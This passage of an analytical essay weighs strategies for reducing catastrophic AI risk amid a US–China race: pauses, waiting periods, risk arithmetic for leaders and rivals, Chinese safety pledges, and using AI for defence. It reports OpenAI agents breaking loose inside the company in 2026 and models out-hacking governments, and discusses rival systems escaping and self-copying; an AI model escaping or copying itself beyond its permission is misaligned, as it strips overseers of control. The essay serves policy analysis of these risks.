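Amodei disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares mainly about time. In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two, if companies used it to advance alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. That is a more modest aim than making the risk very small, because a fall from 20 per cent to 5 per cent would greatly reduce the risk and still leave it alarmingly high. Yudkowsky and Soares think in decades, and suggest that eighty years might well be enough.

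America's present lead over China is about three months, which is too short to allow even Amodei's year or two if America slowed down alone. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that America could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing the loopholes through which Chinese companies get chips and copy American models. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei imagined American companies with a two-year lead spending perhaps six months of it on safety, and said that even this might be futile. Some Chinese progress depends on American models, so an American slowdown would also slow China somewhat and gain more time than the lead alone. Still, on Amodei's figures, America would need either a much longer lead than it has or some agreement with China.

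Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that America is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race anyway, and then as slowly as America could without losing. Amodei opposes a pause and prefers waiting periods, during which a company may not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the next ones. He suggests a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has adopted 14 days as an experiment.

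Lifland likes the method but finds the waiting periods short. According to his group's model, a wait of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. These are medians of very uncertain estimates, but all are well under a year. Häggström (2026) is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, comparing the plan to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

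An agreement would have to offer China something. Goldstein and Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that America must be ready to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal. This complicates Anthropic's view that talks will go best while America has a large lead. A large lead gives America more to bargain with, but China has less reason to sign a deal that preserves it.

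### When is the leader the greater danger?

The company in the lead reaches each dangerous capability first, and until a rival catches up, only its system could do the damage that capability allows. The leader's system may therefore be a greater danger than the careless Chinese system that some American politicians worry about.

Suppose the leader's system has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in each month it runs. Six months later, a rival deploys an equally capable but less carefully built system with a 0.2 per cent chance each month. Nine months after the leader's deployment, the leader has contributed about 0.9 percentage points of risk and the rival about 0.6. Their contributions are equal after a year, and the rival's is larger from then on. In general, if the rival's system is k times as dangerous and arrives L months later, the contributions are equal kL/(k − 1) months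 after the leader's deployment. By then the leader may well have a more capable model, which would restart the comparison.

The events of 2026 fit this pattern. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that Anthropic had found by March that its Mythos model could hack as well as a national government, and that OpenAI agents first broke loose inside the company in May. Nobody has documented similar break-ins by Chinese models, though few people have looked for them. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race. If it is also ahead in capabilities, its share of the danger may be among the largest.

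Several things could make the rival's contribution to the risk larger than the leader's. If the rival were ten times as dangerous and only three months behind, its contribution would overtake the leader's within about three and a half months. If it stole the leader's model, it would not be behind at all. A rival that published its model's weights would also add the risk from everyone who ran a copy. Anthropic says that Chinese developers seem to be moving from open models to keeping their best ones private, which would make publication less likely.

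If the leader holds back a model that fails its tests, or learns from a small accident how to prevent a large one, most of the remaining risk comes from developers that do neither.

The company that accounts for the largest share of the risk cannot always remove it. If the first superintelligence kills everyone, the leading company will probably have built it. But if that company withdraws and the next one builds it instead, withdrawing may have delayed the outcome by only a few months.

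### What Chinese developers do about loss of control

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Zhipu AI, signed a set of AI safety commitments. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) found them very similar to the Seoul pledge, sometimes word for word. The signatories promised to test their models for severe threats, be open about what the models can do, set up safety teams, and take precautions with open-source releases.

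The Chinese companies did not make the core promise of the Seoul pledge, which is to set red lines and say what they would do if a model crossed one. Their commitments therefore include nothing like a promise to stop. But a government ministry guides the industry alliance that led the effort, and the alliance's earlier recommendations became the basis for binding rules on deepfakes and recommendation algorithms, so a voluntary promise may be a better guide to future law in China than in America.

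Alex Colville of the China Media Project warns against reading too much into the words "AI safety". Ten of the 17 companies had input into standards that China's internet regulator released in March 2025. The standards require developers to test a chatbot with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, and violations of "core socialist values" come first. A model could pass such a test by refusing to discuss democracy in Taiwan, but the test would not measure whether it would resist being switched off.

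Chinese institutions have paid some attention to loss of control. TC 260, the national committee that sets cybersecurity standards, lists AI systems that copy themselves without permission among its concerns. Shanghai AI Lab has published a detailed safety framework, written with the organisation Concordia AI. But the lab is a research institute, and its framework does not bind DeepSeek or Moonshot.

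Anthropic reports that only three of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results in 2025, and that none had published tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. Anthropic competes with these companies, and the count is at least a year old. It also leaves out any tests the laboratories ran but did not publish. The figures suggest that outsiders have little basis for estimating the Chinese part of q and no basis for assuming it is low.

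### Publishing safety methods

A developer can try to lower q by publishing ways to make models safer. If a method halved the risk from each of nine rivals, from 5 per cent to 2.5, their combined risk would fall from 37 per cent to about 20. Eliminating a 5 per cent risk from the developer's own model would reduce the total risk by much less.

Rivals have a commercial reason to adopt a method that makes a model follow instructions better, because customers want that. They have less reason to adopt one that uses extra computing power and only prevents a rare disaster. The similarity between the Seoul and Chinese pledges suggests that safety ideas spread between the two countries, but copying a promise is much easier than changing how one trains a model.

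Publishing safety methods can also fail to help because no adequate method exists yet. Hubinger says nobody at Anthropic yet has a plan that would work for superintelligence. If every company adopted a method with a hidden flaw, all their systems could fail for the same reason. Secrecy also hinders publication, as it did with METR's assessment of Anthropic.

### Setting an example

Amodei puts much of his hope in the Race to the Top, in which competitors copy a responsible company's practices. The best evidence for it is a recent example he notes: after Anthropic committed to embedded outside evaluators, the White House Accord advocated similar steps across the industry. But the summer's incidents had alarmed the government and the other companies, so they might have done much the same without Anthropic's example.

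Mowshowitz doubts part of Amodei's evidence about recruits who say they chose Anthropic for its safety practices. Some candidates may mention a practice because they think it will get them hired, which leads other companies to overestimate how much it matters to recruits. That would give Anthropic's example more influence than it deserves, so Mowshowitz's doubt hardly counts against the strategy.

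His other, more serious criticism is that a company that leads by example also has to be near the front, and its progress spurs rivals to go faster. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that a company can set an example from behind, though with less effect. Nobody has measured how much a company's example reduces rivals' risk or how much its progress speeds them up, but if rivals copy a precaution that cuts their monthly risk by a fifth and also build dangerous systems a year earlier because of the competition, leading by example may make things worse.

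Rivals that agree restraint is needed may still not slow down. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), AI executives and researchers increasingly believe that they cannot safely slow the race on their own, and want governments, rivals or other institutions to impose restraint on everyone. A company that believes this may approve of another's restraint but wait for a law before following it.

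A more drastic example might have more effect. The forum post *A frontier AI company should shut down* imagines a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars announcing that it is closing because its product could end the human race, and argues that politicians would have to take notice. Yudkowsky and Soares, however, think that if Sam Altman tried to shut down OpenAI, the company and its partner Microsoft would resist and might well replace him.

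Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a reversible pause. One company would stop capabilities research, move the staff to alignment and products, and invite other companies to join. If they did not, it would start training again. This would limit what the company could lose to a careless rival, and rivals would know they could not count on a permanent advantage. It would be hard to decide when the attempt had failed, because a competitor could delay one model, call that a pause and continue its research. Irving himself observes that companies tend not to act on ambiguous evidence about each other's intentions.

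### Using AI to defend against AI

The remaining way to lower q is to improve defences against rivals' systems, which can work even if rivals change nothing. Amodei expects well-behaved AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against carelessly built ones. The well-behaved systems could repair software before a rival's model attacks it, or detect a model that had escaped. Suppose a rival's system has a 20 per cent chance of escaping, and half of such escapes would lead to catastrophe, so that q is 10 per cent. If better defences meant that only a quarter of escapes led to catastrophe, q would fall to 5 per cent.

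Some evidence suggests that this works for software. Anthropic reports that the makers of the Firefox browser used Claude Mythos Preview to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. But Anthropic sells the model, and its figure counts bugs fixed, not attacks prevented. Browsers are also easier to fix than hospital equipment or power stations, which may run old software for decades. And fixing software does little against a system that works by deceiving or bribing people.

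*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* argues that "one friendly AI does not necessarily stop other unfriendly ones". A defender may have to protect thousands of targets, and an attacker can succeed by finding one the defender missed. The defender's AI probably also has to be at least as capable as the attacker's, so a careful developer that relies on friendly AI for defense has a reason to stay ahead, which conflicts with slowing down.

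Defence also requires giving AI systems wide access to the networks they protect. Anthropic made both Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and its own tests had not revealed Mythos 5's faults. A developer that gave a model with undetected faults free access to a country's power grid might reduce the danger from its rivals' systems but would increase the danger from its own.
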